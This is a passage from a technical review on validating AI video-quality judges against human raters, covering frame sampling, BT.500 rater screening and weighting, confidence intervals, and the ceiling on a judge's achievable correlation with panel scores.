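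Flicker is harder to catch because it is a difference between neighboring frames. If every second frame of the clip is slightly too dark, viewers see a flicker 12 times a second. A program that takes every twelfth frame, or every sixth, gets only the light frames or only the dark ones, so the judge receives a clip without flicker.

Lowering a video's resolution removes detail much as sitting farther from the screen does. Shrinking a frame from 1,080 lines to 360 merges each block of nine pixels into one. A viewer would lose about as much detail by moving back from 3.2 picture heights to 9.6.

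Frame sampling can also make comparisons between generators unfair. If the software always takes eight frames per clip, it samples a four-second clip twice a second and a ten-second clip less than once a second. A generator that makes longer clips then has an advantage, because more of its mistakes can fall between the sampled frames.

In *No Corners Cut*, Rao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on video from generators that accept a new prompt while the video is running. Each video lasted 60 seconds, with a new prompt every ten seconds. The judge, a vision-language model, answered ten yes-or-no questions for each of 11 measures. It received three frames from a ten-second segment to assess physical plausibility, and six consecutive frames from near the middle to assess flicker and continuity of motion. The human raters watched continuous playback at normal speed.

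Across 13 generation methods, the Spearman correlation between the judge's scores and each method's win rate in human comparisons ranged from 0.78 to 0.93. It was lowest for physical plausibility and was 0.88 for continuity of motion. A few frames were therefore enough to rank the methods fairly well, but this does not show that the judge can find flaws in a particular clip. At 16 frames per second, six frames are less than 4% of a ten-second segment. Flaws missed at random moments average out over many videos, but if a method flickers mainly just after each change of prompt, a check in the middle of the segment would miss it.

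Rao and colleagues did not show raters the judge's sampled frames, so their results cannot show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from missing frames. A comparison in *LabInstruct*'s field would not show this either.

 That 2026 benchmark, which scores generated videos of laboratory procedures, varied the frames that the judge received but not what people saw.

*IsoVRBench* (2026) varied what raters saw. It paired clips with versions in which a generator had kept certain keyframes and remade the motion between them. When raters watched the videos, they preferred the original in 17 of the 20 pairs where they had a preference. When they saw single frames from 17 of the same pairs, they never preferred the original. In a larger check, raters compared stills from 45 clips, taken at the moment the two versions differed most, and judged 41 of the pairs equal. A judge that scores frames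 one at a time is unlikely to detect this kind of flaw, however many frames it receives.

### Experiments with frame sampling

Several recent studies ran the same judge at two, four and eight frames per second. Some measured how the generators' scores changed, and others measured how well the judge agreed with people.

| | Measure | 2 per second | 4 per second | 8 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
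| *LabInstruct*, GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Mean score of generators | 22.6 | 30.7 | 35.2 |
| *RoboJudge* (2026), GPT-5.5 as judge | Correlation with people | 0.620 | 0.618 | 0.620 |
| *RoboJudge*, Qwen3.5-9B as judge | Correlation with people | 0.363 | 0.401 | No further gain |
| *VideoScore2* (2025), physical plausibility | Correlation with people | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The *LabInstruct* result resembles the one from the two monitors. The mean score rose by more than half, yet the same three generators led at every sampling rate. The rise was uneven, so the gaps between the leaders changed. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the mean stayed between 34.5 and 36.3. A *LabInstruct* score is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the judge and the sampling rate.

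Showing a judge more frames did not reliably make it agree more closely with people. *VideoScore2*, a trained scorer, did best at two frames per second, and the paper suggests that extra frames add redundancy and noise. *Omni-Judge* (2026) offers another possible explanation for its own irregular results, which is that a model performs poorly at frame rates unlike those in its training.

Adding frames may also lower the resolution of each one. In *WorldReasonBench* (2026), a five-second video took up about 4,500 visual tokens (the units in which a model receives pictures) at two frames per second, 9,000 at four and 12,200 at eight. Going from four to eight frames per second doubled the number of frames but added only about a third more tokens, so each frame apparently got fewer. If the software shrank the frames to fit a limit, the experiment changed both frame rate and resolution.

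Stable scores are weak evidence that a judge has seen enough, because a judge that ignores motion will also give stable scores. In *Time Blindness* (2025), three people tried to identify the content of clips that reveal it only through change over time. They were right about 95% of the time at 20 or 30 frames per second, 59% at 10 and never at 1. Four vision-language models scored zero at every rate. Those models are now old, but a developer can test a current judge by shuffling a clip's frames or inserting a brief flicker. If the motion score does not fall, the judge is not using the motion.

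Developers can also choose frames based on motion. *Artifact-Aware Evaluation for High-Quality Video Generation* (2026) estimates how each part of the picture moves, finds the moments when the motion is least stable and samples a run of frames around them. This should catch more brief deformations than even spacing does. But the judge then receives frames from each clip's worst moments, so its scores are not comparable with scores from evenly spaced frames.

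The judge's prompt corresponds to the raters' instructions. If raters grade motion without seeing the text that produced the clip, the judge should not see it either. Rao and colleagues gave their judge no text when it assessed continuity of motion. A judge's answers can also vary between runs with identical input. *KeyFrame-Compass* (2026) measured this variation by running its judge five times on the same videos.

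### What to fix and report

For the raters:

- the make, model, size, resolution and refresh rate of the screens, and confirmation that motion processing was off
- the viewing distance in picture heights
- the room light, peak luminance and background, or, for an online panel, the checks used and the share of submissions that passed
- the length of sessions, and whether raters could replay clips or read the prompt

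For the judge:

- the exact model version and settings
- the number of frames, their times in the clip and the rule for choosing them
- the size of each frame after any shrinking or cropping
- the full wording of the question, and whether it included the generator's prompt
- the number of runs and how much the scores varied

For both:

- the video files, with their frame rate and compression settings, which should be identical for raters and judge
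- the results of a small extra test in which some raters see only the judge's frames, at the judge's resolution

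## Training, screening and weighting raters

People grade the same clip differently, even on identical screens. Some are stricter than others, some misunderstand the question, some stop paying attention and some dislike cartoons. Experimenters can prevent some of these differences by preparing raters well, and correct others when they analyze the results. But the usual corrections don't always separate carelessness from genuine opinions, such as a dislike of cartoons.

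### Preparing the panel

The ITU's BT.500 standard distinguishes non-experts from experts, who know the kinds of flaw the system under test may introduce. Either group may take part, depending on the purpose of the test, but people closely involved in developing the system may not.

The standard does not explain this exclusion, but it guards against two risks. An engineer who knows that a generator tends to blur fingers will look at the fingers and notice faults that most viewers miss. The engineer may also recognize the generator from its usual lighting or camera movement, even when its name is hidden, and may want one generator to win.

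Before the session, raters read an eye chart, with glasses if they need them, and take a color-blindness test using colored plates. The experimenter then explains the rating method, the scale, the timing and the likely kinds of flaw. Training clips show the range and types of flaw. They should be about as demanding as the test clips but must not include any of the test clips.

For generated video, the clips used to train raters might include one with a warped hand, one with a flickering background, and one that is sharp and smooth but ignores its prompt. The choice of clips affects the ratings, because people who have just seen ten warped hands will pay more attention to hands. If the panel is supposed to represent ordinary viewers, the clips should cover the whole rating scale without concentrating on one fault.

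The first session opens with about five clips whose grades the experimenter discards, and later sessions open with about three. These clips give raters time to settle on a standard. A rater who gives a 5 to the first decent clip has no higher grade left when a better one appears. The remaining clips follow in random order, and the experimenter can repeat some in later sessions to check whether raters grade them similarly each time.

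The ITU also asks for as much detail as possible about the panel, such as age range, gender, occupation and level of expertise. It cites a study that found systematic differences between laboratories' results, and suggests that differences in raters' skill may be the cause.

### The rejection rule in BT.500

BT.500's older screening method looks for raters whose grades are often far from the panel's. For each clip, the experimenter calculates the mean grade, the standard deviation S (the typical distance of a grade from the mean) and the kurtosis,

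β₂ = m₄ / m₂²,

where m₂ is the average squared distance from the mean and m₄ is the average of the distances raised to the fourth power. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few grades lie very far out. If it is between 2 and 4, a grade counts as outlying when it is at least 2S from the mean. Otherwise the grade has to be at least √20 × S away, or about 4.5S.

Let P be the number of a rater's grades that are outlying on the high side, Q the number on the low side and L the total number of grades from that rater. The experimenter discards all the rater's grades if

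(P + Q) / L > 0.05 and |P − Q| / (P + Q) < 0.3.

Here is the rule applied to two raters who each graded 200 clips:

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Grades far above the panel | 14 | 1 |
| Grades far below the panel | 10 | 23 |
| Outlying share | 24/200 = 12% | 24/200 = 12% |
| Imbalance | 4/24 = 17% | 22/24 = 92% |
| Result | Rejected | Kept |

Rater A is erratic, while rater B is strict. If B, one of 15 raters on the panel, grades every clip one grade too low, each clip's mean falls by about 0.07 and the ranking stays the same. Removing B would improve the results little and discard 200 usable grades.

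The ITU restricts the rule to panels with relatively few raters (for example, fewer than 20), all non-experts. Experimenters should also apply the rule only once. Removing a rater narrows the spread of the remaining grades, so a second pass could reject people who passed the first.

Small panels cause a further problem. An extreme grade increases the standard deviation as well as its own distance from the mean, so none of N grades can lie more than (N − 1)/√N standard deviations from their mean. Therefore, no grade can reach the 4.5S threshold in a panel of fewer than 22 raters. For 15 raters, the maximum is 3.6. If 14 of them give a clip 4 and one gives it 1, the kurtosis is 13, so the 4.5S threshold applies and the 1 does not count as outlying. If the other 14 grades had ranged from 2 to 5, the same 1 could have counted.

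With four raters the maximum is 1.5, below even the 2S threshold, so the rule can never reject anyone, however carelessly they grade. The rule needs at least six grades per clip to have any effect.

BT.500 also describes a simpler check, correlating each rater's grades with the panel's means. The experimenter calculates the Pearson and Spearman correlations and uses the lower. For single-clip methods such as absolute category rating, a rater passes with a correlation above 0.7. If the panel's average correlation minus one standard deviation is below 0.7, that figure becomes the threshold. A strict but consistent rater can still pass, because subtracting one grade from every score does not change the correlation.

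This check is less demanding when the test includes very good and very bad clips, because almost everyone can tell them apart. In *MSVBench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), people graded 20 methods of making multi-shot videos. Three averaged 1.00 for motion, the lowest possible grade. Raters who agree about clips like these may still disagree about the better ones, so it is worth recalculating the correlation without the extremes.

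### Estimating bias and inconsistency

Rejection discards all of a rater's grades or none, and it can miss bad data. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) describes a Netflix dataset in which a software fault shuffled four raters' grades among the clips. All four had enough outlying grades to meet the BT.500 rule's first condition for rejection. But one rater happened to have too many outliers on the same side of the mean to meet the second, so the rule rejected only three.

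Li and colleagues, most of whom worked at Netflix, proposed a method that keeps every rater but gives erratic ones less influence. The current edition of BT.500 includes it for difficult conditions such as online panels and tests spread over several laboratories. The method treats each grade as the sum of three parts:

grade = clip's quality + rater's bias + random error.

Bias is how far a rater's grades lie above or below the panel's on average. Inconsistency, written σ, is the typical size of the rater's random error. A program estimates all of these together:

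1. Average each clip's grades to get a first estimate of its quality.
2. Subtract the clips' estimated quality from a rater's grades. The average difference is that rater's bias.
3. Subtract both the quality and the bias from each grade. The standard deviation of a rater's remainders is that rater's inconsistency.
4. Estimate each clip's quality again from the bias-corrected grades, giving each grade a weight of 1/σ².
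5. Recalculate the biases and return to step 3, until the estimates stop changing.

For example, three raters grade one clip:

| | Bias-corrected grade | Inconsistency | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater C | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| Rater D | 4.2 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| Rater E | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.44 |

The plain average is 3.40. The weighted average is

(4.00 × 4.0 + 4.00 × 4.2 + 0.44 × 2.0) / 8.44 = 3.99.

Rater E still counts, but with only 5% of the weight.

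Correcting for bias matters most when raters see different clips, as they usually do online. If one of a clip's ten raters is a full grade too strict, the clip's mean score falls by 0.1 relative to clips that person didn't rate. The ITU's P.913 standard already included a bias correction, to which Li and colleagues added the weights and the repetition.

Anyone who programs this method should follow the paper or the reference code that the ITU prints in BT.500, because the standard's written description contains mistakes. Its formula for inconsistency uses a rater's raw grades instead of the remainders from step 3, so inconsistency would depend mostly on how high the grades are, and strict raters would get extra weight. The description also refers to the wrong equation for updating the bias, one for rank correlation. Read literally, it divides by the square root of the number of raters twice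 when calculating the confidence interval, which would make the interval five times too narrow for a panel of 25.

Li and colleagues tested their model on 22 sets of ratings. It fitted every set better than plain averages or the older ITU methods did, according to a measure that penalizes extra parameters. On ordinary laboratory data, though, the old and new methods gave very similar scores, so using the new model would improve the results of a well-run laboratory test very little.

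The benefit was clearer in harder conditions. In an online test of 1,859 clips with about 290 grades each, Li and colleagues compared scores based on a random tenth of the grades with scores based on all of them. The new method gave the closest agreement. They also reanalyzed VQEG's first trial. In 24 comparisons between pairs of laboratories, the new method gave a higher correlation than the BT.500 rejection rule in 17, the same correlation in two and a lower one in five. They acknowledge that they can't show directly which method is most accurate, because nobody knows the clips' true quality.

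The weights can also favor a careless rater over a careful one. Suppose the clips' quality has a standard deviation of only 0.3, and a bored rater gives every clip a 3. The standard deviation of that rater's remainders is then also about 0.3. A careful rater whose random error has a standard deviation of 0.6 would get a quarter of the bored rater's weight. Repeating clips won't reveal the problem, because the bored rater gives the same grade each time. Experimenters should therefore check for raters who barely vary their grades before calculating any weights.

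### Experts and ordinary viewers

Pinson compared experts with ordinary viewers in 12 sets of results. The experts had specialized experience relevant to the material, such as physicians rating ultrasound images. Pinson found no evidence that the two groups ranked pictures differently, but the experts were sometimes better at telling the pictures apart.

In two studies from Ghent, on medical video and on removing noise from video, experts had 20% to 40% fewer ties (pairs with no statistically significant difference) than ordinary viewers. The medical panels had fewer experts (nine or ten) than ordinary viewers (16 or 17), so panel size does not explain the experts' advantage there. A study of first-responder video found about as many ties in both groups. However, its ordinary viewers worked in related fields and knew something of what first responders need.

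A developer comparing two similar versions of a generator could therefore learn more from ten animators than from ten ordinary viewers. But the developer would need ordinary viewers to find out whether the audience would notice the difference.

The finding that both groups rank pictures alike may not hold for every fault in generated video. A clip of a chemist pouring the wrong liquid can be sharp, smooth and attractive, so ordinary viewers might rank it first while chemists rank it last. If both groups take part, analyzing their grades separately is safer, because screening may treat a few well-informed people as outliers.

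### Panels in recent studies

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Quality Assessment for AI-Generated Human-Centric Videos*, followed much of the broadcast procedure. They recruited 33 people to grade clips in a laboratory. The 20,000 clips showed people and came from 24 generators. The raters scored picture quality, motion and match to the prompt separately, and also compared pairs of clips made from the same prompt.

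Raters first studied the criteria and many examples, then took a qualifying test with 15 clips or pairs. Only those who passed continued. The test catches misunderstandings before they affect the data. But it needs correct answers to score against, and if those answers reflect the researchers' own taste, the test selects people who share it. Questions with clear answers, such as whether a clip flickers or shows three people, reduce this risk.

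Wu and colleagues checked the grades after every batch and barred outlying raters from later batches. They then screened the grades for all 20,000 clips again using BT.500. This is much more removal than the ITU intended. Experimenters are supposed to apply its rule once, to a panel of fewer than about 20 raters.

After screening, they converted each grade to a distance from the rater's mean, in units of that rater's standard deviation, and rescaled the result so that most scores fall between 0 and 100. If two raters' grades both have a standard deviation of 0.8, but one rater averages 3.0 and the other 2.0, a 4 from the first and a 3 from the second both become 71. This removes differences in strictness and in how widely people use the scale. Unlike the weighting method, it doesn't correct for inconsistency, so someone who grades at random has as much influence as a careful rater.

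For the pairs, Wu and colleagues kept only the majority's choice. With five raters, a vote of 3 to 2 and a vote of 5 to 0 would give the same label, although the first suggests a near tie. Keeping the vote counts as well would require no extra ratings.

In *RGC-VQA*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a smaller panel to grade 2,100 clips that were recorded by robots rather than generated. Fifteen students trained on examples, practiced on about 20 clips and graded all 2,100. Screening based on the ITU's guidelines rejected none of the students, but Jin and colleagues deleted 2.46% of the individual grades as outliers. BT.500's rule sensibly removes raters rather than single grades. If 15 careful raters' grades follow a bell curve, about 3% will lie more than two standard deviations from the mean by chance, and deleting them makes the panel look more unanimous than it was.

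Video-Bench, another collection of generated video, has far fewer raters per clip. It contains 8,799 clips from seven generators, each graded by four people on nine dimensions. *Aligning Human Sense* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a judge. Using few raters per clip leaves money for a wider variety of clips, but four are too few for the BT.500 rejection rule to work. The weighting method suits such data better because it estimates each rater's bias and inconsistency from all the clips that person graded. The number of raters a clip needs depends on how precise its score has to be.

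### When raters disagree about taste

All of these methods treat the panel's view as the standard and a rater's disagreement with it as error. That is reasonable for a blurred picture, but less so for a clip in the style of a watercolor, which some people will love and others will find ugly. Averaging the two groups' ratings gives a score that may match nobody's opinion, and screening can make this worse by removing the smaller group's ratings.

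Pinson regards random variation in a person's grades as normal and says experimenters should accept it, noting that some researchers keep noisy raters for this reason. Pinson also mentions that specialists have privately reported rare clips on which raters seem to hold two genuinely different opinions. Such clips may be more common in generated video, where systems differ in style as well as in technical quality.

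The weighting method cannot represent a split like this, because it assumes that each clip has one true quality. Li and colleagues simplified an earlier model that had allowed for ambiguous clips, which made the estimates faster and more stable. The drawback appears in an invented test with 15 raters and equal numbers of realistic and painted clips. All the raters think the realistic clips deserve a 3, but ten think the painted clips deserve a 4 and five think they deserve a 2. Each rater's random error is 0.5.

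A plain average puts the painted clips ahead by 0.33. The weighting method gives less weight to the five raters who dislike them, because their remainders are large. This moves the estimates toward the majority, which makes the five look even more inconsistent. When the calculation settles, these five, a third of the panel, have about a tenth of the weight, and the painted clips lead by about 0.8. A developer would conclude that viewers strongly prefer the painted style, although one in three dislikes it.

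Repeated clips can help separate taste from error. If a rater gives the same painted clip a 2 in both sessions, that is probably a stable opinion, while a 1 followed by a 5 suggests carelessness. In the invented test, the five raters would repeat their own grades as reliably as the other ten. If the model estimates high inconsistency for a rater whose repeated grades agree, the experimenter should therefore look for a difference in taste before reducing that rater's weight. The repeats need to be far enough apart that raters don't remember their first answer.

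Another response is to keep the whole distribution of grades rather than only the mean. A judge would then learn to predict what share of viewers would give each grade. Such a prediction can be scored with the Wasserstein distance, which on a five-grade scale is the average number of grades the predicted opinions would have to move to match the real ones. Suppose half the panel gives a clip 1 and half gives it 5. A judge that predicts a 3 from everyone gets the mean right but has a distance of 2, while a judge that predicts half 2s and half 4s has a distance of 1.

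Zhai and colleagues use this distance and call their judge's output a distribution, but their method does not preserve disagreement between raters. They keep a clip's human grades only if all four raters agree, or if a single rater differs from the most common grade by no more than one. They train a scoring program on those clips and replace the human grades of all other clips with its scores. A clip graded 1, 1, 5 and 5 therefore gets a new score from a program trained only on clips whose raters agreed or nearly agreed.

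The target for each clip is then a single point, with one value for each dimension of quality. The Wasserstein distance to a single point is zero only when the judge's whole prediction is at that point, so this part of the training pushes the judge toward certainty. Zhai and colleagues then used the judge to train video generators. Their approach may well remove careless grades, but it also removes differences in taste.

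To preserve those differences, a developer would have to train the judge on the original share of raters who chose each grade. Four raters per clip can only roughly estimate those shares, since each rater accounts for 25% of the ratings.

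## How precise human scores are and the limit this sets on a judge

If 15 people give a clip an average score of 3.6, another 15 might give it 3.4 or 3.9. One score can't match every panel, so even a perfect judge won't match a panel's scores exactly. An experimenter can estimate the likely error in a panel's scores, and from that the highest correlation with them that any judge could reach.

### The confidence interval of one score

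In BT.500, the ITU gives the 95% confidence interval of a mean opinion score (MOS) as

MOS ± 1.96 × S / √N,

where S is the standard deviation of the clip's grades and N is the number of raters. If S is 0.8, the interval is ±0.40 with 15 raters, ±0.32 with 24 and ±0.20 with 60. Because of the square root, halving the interval takes four times as many people.

There is a 95% probability that the MOS is within this distance of the score a very large panel would give. This holds only if the grades are distributed suitably, and the formula makes the interval too narrow for small panels, which give a poor estimate of S. The usual remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger number from Student's t-distribution. For four raters that number is 3.18, so an S of 0.8 gives an interval of ±1.27 instead of ±0.78. Even this fails if all four raters give the clip a 4, because S and the width of the interval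 are then zero, although a fifth rater might well have given a 3.

The interval also accounts only for chance differences in who was on the panel. If all the raters watched on phones too small to show a flicker, adding more raters would narrow the interval, but the score would still be too high for television.

### How far apart two scores must be

Most experimenters want to know whether one clip is better than another. Both scores are uncertain, so the difference between them is more uncertain than either score. A common check is Student's t-test, which compares the difference with the scatter in the grades. At the 95% confidence level, a difference is significant if one at least that large would occur less than one time in 20 when the clips were equally good.

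Pinson used this t-test to measure the precision of whole experiments, using 89 datasets from experiments with absolute category rating (ACR). For each dataset, Pinson ran the t-test on every pair of clips rated by the same people and grouped the pairs by the gap between their scores, in steps of 0.1. Precision is measured as the gap at which 95% of the pairs differ significantly, so a smaller gap means a more precise experiment.

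*Confidence Intervals for Subjective Tests and Objective Metrics* (Pinson, 2020), an earlier version of this work, gives typical values for carefully run tests. The value for 24 raters comes from 16 VQEG tests, and the other values come from smaller panels drawn at random from the same data.

| Raters | Gap at which 95% of pairs differ significantly |
|---|---|
| 24 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 1.1 |
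| 6 | 1.5 |

These are close to the best that experimenters can expect. An ordinary test with 24 raters may need a gap of up to 0.7, and the later study gives a range of 1.0 to 1.4 for nine raters. A gap of 0.3 or less is very hard to reach and would take far more raters than most tests have.

Precision also depends on what raters have to weigh up. One test with 26 raters had a value of 1.3, more than twice the usual figure. Its clips paired sound and pictures of very different quality, such as a good picture with poor sound, and the raters apparently disagreed about how to weigh the two. Pinson suggests that a clip with a good foreground and a poor background could have the same effect. Generated video often mixes good and bad in this way, as in a beautiful street scene where one pedestrian has three legs, so 24 raters may give less precise scores for it than they did for compressed television.

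The 0.5 figure refers to the gap observed in the panel's scores, which can differ from the true gap. If a very large panel would score two clips exactly 0.5 apart, a test with 24 raters would show a smaller gap about half the time, and many of those results would not be significant. An experimenter who wants to be fairly sure of detecting a true difference of 0.5 therefore needs more than 24 raters.

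Making more comparisons also requires a stricter significance test. If 100 pairs of clips were all truly equal, about five would still come out significant by chance. In *Subjective Assessment Experiments That Recruit Few Observers With Repetitions (FOWR)*, Pérez, Janowski and colleagues cite an analysis by Brunnström and Barkowsky that accounts for this. With 100 comparisons, 24 raters could not reliably separate clips whose scores differed by less than 1.0, and detecting a difference of 0.5 required 80 raters.

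### Why the standards ask for different panels

Under BT.500, experimenters should label a study with fewer than 15 raters informal. According to the software company Fora Soft, the 2023 edition of P.910 sets a minimum of 24 raters in a controlled setting and 35 elsewhere, and allows 15 only for a pilot study. A study with 15 raters could therefore count as a full test under BT.500 but only as a pilot under P.910.

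The ITU has recommended panels of 15 people for decades. The newer figure of 24 came from P.913. Pinson traces it to the experience of VQEG's experts and to the test that six laboratories ran in ten settings, in which panels of 24 gave much more repeatable results than panels of 15. The figure of 35 for public places comes from the same test. However, Pérez and colleagues mention a study by Winkler that recommended 15. According to BT.500, the right number depends on the sensitivity of the method and the size of the difference that the experimenter hopes to find.

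Speech researchers often use only six to twelve listeners per recording because they want to rate the codec, and they average its scores over many recordings. In one speech test with eight votes per recording, the scores of two recordings had to differ by 1.4 points to show a reliable difference in quality. When Pinson pooled the 512 votes for each codec setting, a difference of 0.3 between settings was enough. Someone who ranks video generators can also collect few votes per clip and average over many clips, but will learn little about any single clip.

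Asking the same few people to rate each clip several times is a poorer substitute, because repetition averages out each person's random errors but not their tastes. Pérez and colleagues tried it with three or four raters and found the results comparable to those of a high-performing automated judge. That may be good enough for a quick look at a new codec, but it is a weak basis for validating a judge, since any disagreement could come from errors in the panel's scores as easily as from errors in the judge's.

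### When two laboratories run the same test

A precise test should also give the same answer when someone else repeats it. Pinson examined 88 comparisons in which two laboratories had shown the same clips to different people. For each pair of clips, each laboratory could find the first significantly better, the second significantly better, or no significant difference. The two laboratories' combined findings fall into four categories, and the table shows how common each was in the 2020 report. The report separates tests with a wide range of quality from VQEG's first trial, where the range was narrow.

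| Outcome | What the laboratories found | Wide range | Narrow range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed ranking | Both found the same clip significantly better | 63% | 45% |
| Agreed tie | Neither found a significant difference | 17% | 28% |
| Unconfirmed | Only one found a significant difference | 19% | 26% |
| Disagree | Each found a different clip significantly better | 0.17% | 0.32% |

Outright contradictions are rare, averaging about 0.15% of pairs in the later study. That average leaves out one pair of laboratories with a rate of 1.82%. Raters there may have written some scores in the wrong place on paper forms, and the two laboratories also ran the method somewhat differently.

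Failures to confirm are much more common. Judging from the percentages, when one laboratory found a significant difference, the other confirmed it about 87% of the time in the wide-range tests and 78% in the narrow ones. A developer who compares two similar generators can therefore expect a fair number of significant differences between clips to lose their significance when somebody repeats the test.

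Pinson recommends investigating when more than 0.31% of pairs are contradictory, and regards anything above 1% as a sign of a real difference in the method, the viewing environment, how the laboratories ran the test, or the raters. A test with 168 clips has 14,028 pairs, so these thresholds are about 43 and 140 contradictory pairs. The average of 0.15% is about 21 pairs.

Some changes to a test cause far more contradictions than others. In two studies, first responders graded videos on the five-grade scale and also said whether each was acceptable for their work. The two sets of answers contradicted each other in nearly 8% of pairs. In a Netflix study that used two kinds of monitor, contradictions occurred in at most 0.04% of pairs.

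The comparison works only if everyone in a laboratory rates all of its clips. Pinson reports that when different people rate different clips, rater bias can raise the share of contradictions to 45%. Developers who divide clips among online raters should therefore correct for bias first.

### The highest correlation a judge can reach

Two careful panels agree closely but not perfectly: Pérez and colleagues compared laboratories in three sets of experiments and found median Pearson correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. The imprecision of human scores similarly limits how closely a judge can agree with them. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) shows how to calculate this limit from the votes.

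Let Y be a clip's true quality, meaning the average that an endless panel would give it. Let X be its MOS from n votes. Individual votes for the same clip vary around Y, and v is their variance (the square of their standard deviation), averaged over the clips. The derivation has four steps:

1. Averaging n independent votes divides their variance by n, so the error in a clip's MOS has a variance of v/n.
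2. This error is unrelated to true quality, so the variances add up: Var(X) = Var(Y) + v/n.
3. The error doesn't help or hurt a judge that has never seen the votes. The judge's correlation with the MOS is therefore its correlation with true quality multiplied by √(Var(Y) / Var(X)).
4. No judge can have a correlation with true quality above 1.

The correlation ceiling is therefore

√( Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + v/n) ).

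More votes raise the ceiling, and so does a wider range of quality among the clips. Suppose v is 0.72, so votes for one clip typically differ from its true quality by about 0.85 of a grade. The table compares a varied set of clips, whose true quality has a variance of 0.5, with a set of similar clips, whose true quality has a variance of 0.1.

| Votes per clip | Ceiling for varied clips | Ceiling for similar clips |
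|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

A television engineer could often ignore the ceiling, because it is very close to 1 when clips vary in quality and each gets 24 votes. With three votes per clip and clips of similar quality, even a judge that scored every clip at its true quality would be expected to reach only 0.54.

The judge's prediction error also has a lower limit. Even a perfect judge would typically miss the MOS by √(v/n), which is 0.17 of a grade with 24 votes, 0.49 with three and 0.85 with one.

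### Calculating the ceiling from real votes

Nobody can observe true quality, but step 2 lets an experimenter estimate its variance, Var(Y). The experimenter calculates the variance of each clip's votes, averages these variances to get v, and subtracts v/n from the variance of the clips' mean scores.

Say a developer has 300 clips with three votes each. The votes for a clip have an average variance of 0.72, and the 300 mean scores have a variance of 0.34. Noise accounts for 0.72/3, or 0.24, of the variance in the means, which leaves 0.10 for real differences in quality. The ceiling on a judge's correlation with the mean scores is √(0.10/0.34), or 0.54.

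Pieper and Voran did this for 18 tests, 14 of speech, two of images and two of video. The average variance of the votes ranged from 0.42 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.64. The ceilings ranged from 0.86, for a speech test with 3.5 votes per recording, to 0.99. All 18 tests covered nearly the whole scale from 1 to 5, because Pieper and Voran excluded any that did not. Ceilings for a set of clips from several good video generators could be much lower.

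Many datasets come with mean scores only, and a set with one vote per clip has no variance within clips to measure. Pieper and Voran offer two substitutes. One is to use the average of 0.64 from their tests. The other is a model that treats a vote as 1 plus the number of heads in four tosses of a biased coin. For a clip with a true quality of 4, the coin lands heads three times out of four. The variance of the votes is then

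(Y − 1)(5 − Y) / 4,

or 1 in the middle of the scale and 0 at either end. This makes sense, since a clip can have an average of exactly 5 only if everyone gives it a 5.

The coin model overestimated the variance in 17 of the 18 tests, perhaps because people grading a middling clip choose the extreme grades less often than the model predicts. Its ceilings were still within about 0.02 of those calculated from the votes, while those from the fixed average were off by up to 0.05. An experimenter can therefore estimate the ceiling fairly well without the individual votes, at least when the clips cover the whole scale. Pieper and Voran did not compare any actual judge's scores with the ceilings.

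### What the ceiling assumes

The most important assumption is that votes average out to the truth. Pieper and Voran call it the bedrock of all subjective tests, and it is reasonable for blur or blocky compression. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all raters share. If no one on the panel knows that a chemist in a video is pouring the wrong liquid, the "true quality" in the formula is the average score from an infinitely large panel that doesn't know either. A judge that also missed the mistake could still reach the ceiling, while one that spotted it would correlate less with the panel's scores.

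The formula also requires independent votes. Pieper and Voran count rater bias as part of the variance of the votes, which is right when each clip gets its own random set of raters. If the same three people rate every clip, their biases shift all the scores equally and don't affect the correlation, so the formula sets the ceiling too low. Pérez and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.34 for the standard deviation of rater bias. In the example with 300 clips, removing that much bias would lower v to about 0.60 and raise the ceiling from 0.54 to about 0.64. When every rater scores every clip, it is better to subtract each rater's bias before calculating v.

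The derivation applies to Pearson correlation. Pieper and Voran leave Spearman correlation to future work, so a developer who reports only Spearman can use the ceiling only as a rough guide.

### Reading a correlation for generated video

Validation sets for generated video can have far fewer votes per clip than a television test. Video-Bench, for instance, has four raters for each clip. Quality may also vary little between clips if they all come from recent generators. Both factors lower the highest correlation a judge can be expected to reach with the human scores, so a reported correlation is hard to interpret without knowing that limit.

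Suppose two papers each report a Pearson correlation of 0.50. The first used similar clips with three votes each, where the ceiling is 0.54. Dividing the result by the ceiling, as in step 3, estimates the judge's correlation with true quality at about 0.92. The second used varied clips with 24 votes each, and the same calculation gives 0.51. The first judge is probably excellent on its clips, while the second is mediocre. The division magnifies any error in the ceiling, so the corrected figure is only approximate when there are few votes.

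A low ceiling can also make a weak judge look good compared with human raters. Developers sometimes compare a judge's agreement with raters to the raters' agreement with each other. A second panel of equal size is as noisy as the first, so the expected correlation between the two is the square of the ceiling. For varied clips with three votes each, this correlation is 0.68. A judge with a correlation of 0.72 would agree with the panel better than a second panel would, yet its correlation with true quality would be only about 0.88. Two panels of 24 would have an expected correlation of 0.94, which is much harder to beat.

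Having few votes per clip does less harm when the aim is to rank generators. Suppose each generator has 100 clips with three votes per clip, and different raters are spread evenly over the generators. Each generator's average then rests on 300 votes, with a noise variance of only 0.72/300, or 0.0024. If the generators' true averages have a variance of 0.04, the ceiling on a judge's correlation is 0.97. The same judge could therefore have a correlation of 0.95 over generators and 0.50 over similar clips, so a paper should state which one it reports.

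The ceiling is an expected value, so a judge's correlation may exceed it by luck, especially on a small set of clips, but should not do so consistently. If the correlation is 0.75 on several sets where the ceiling is 0.54, the developer should first check whether the calculation of v included the biases of raters who saw every clip. A correction like the one in the example above would raise the ceiling by about 0.10, less than half of the 0.21 gap.

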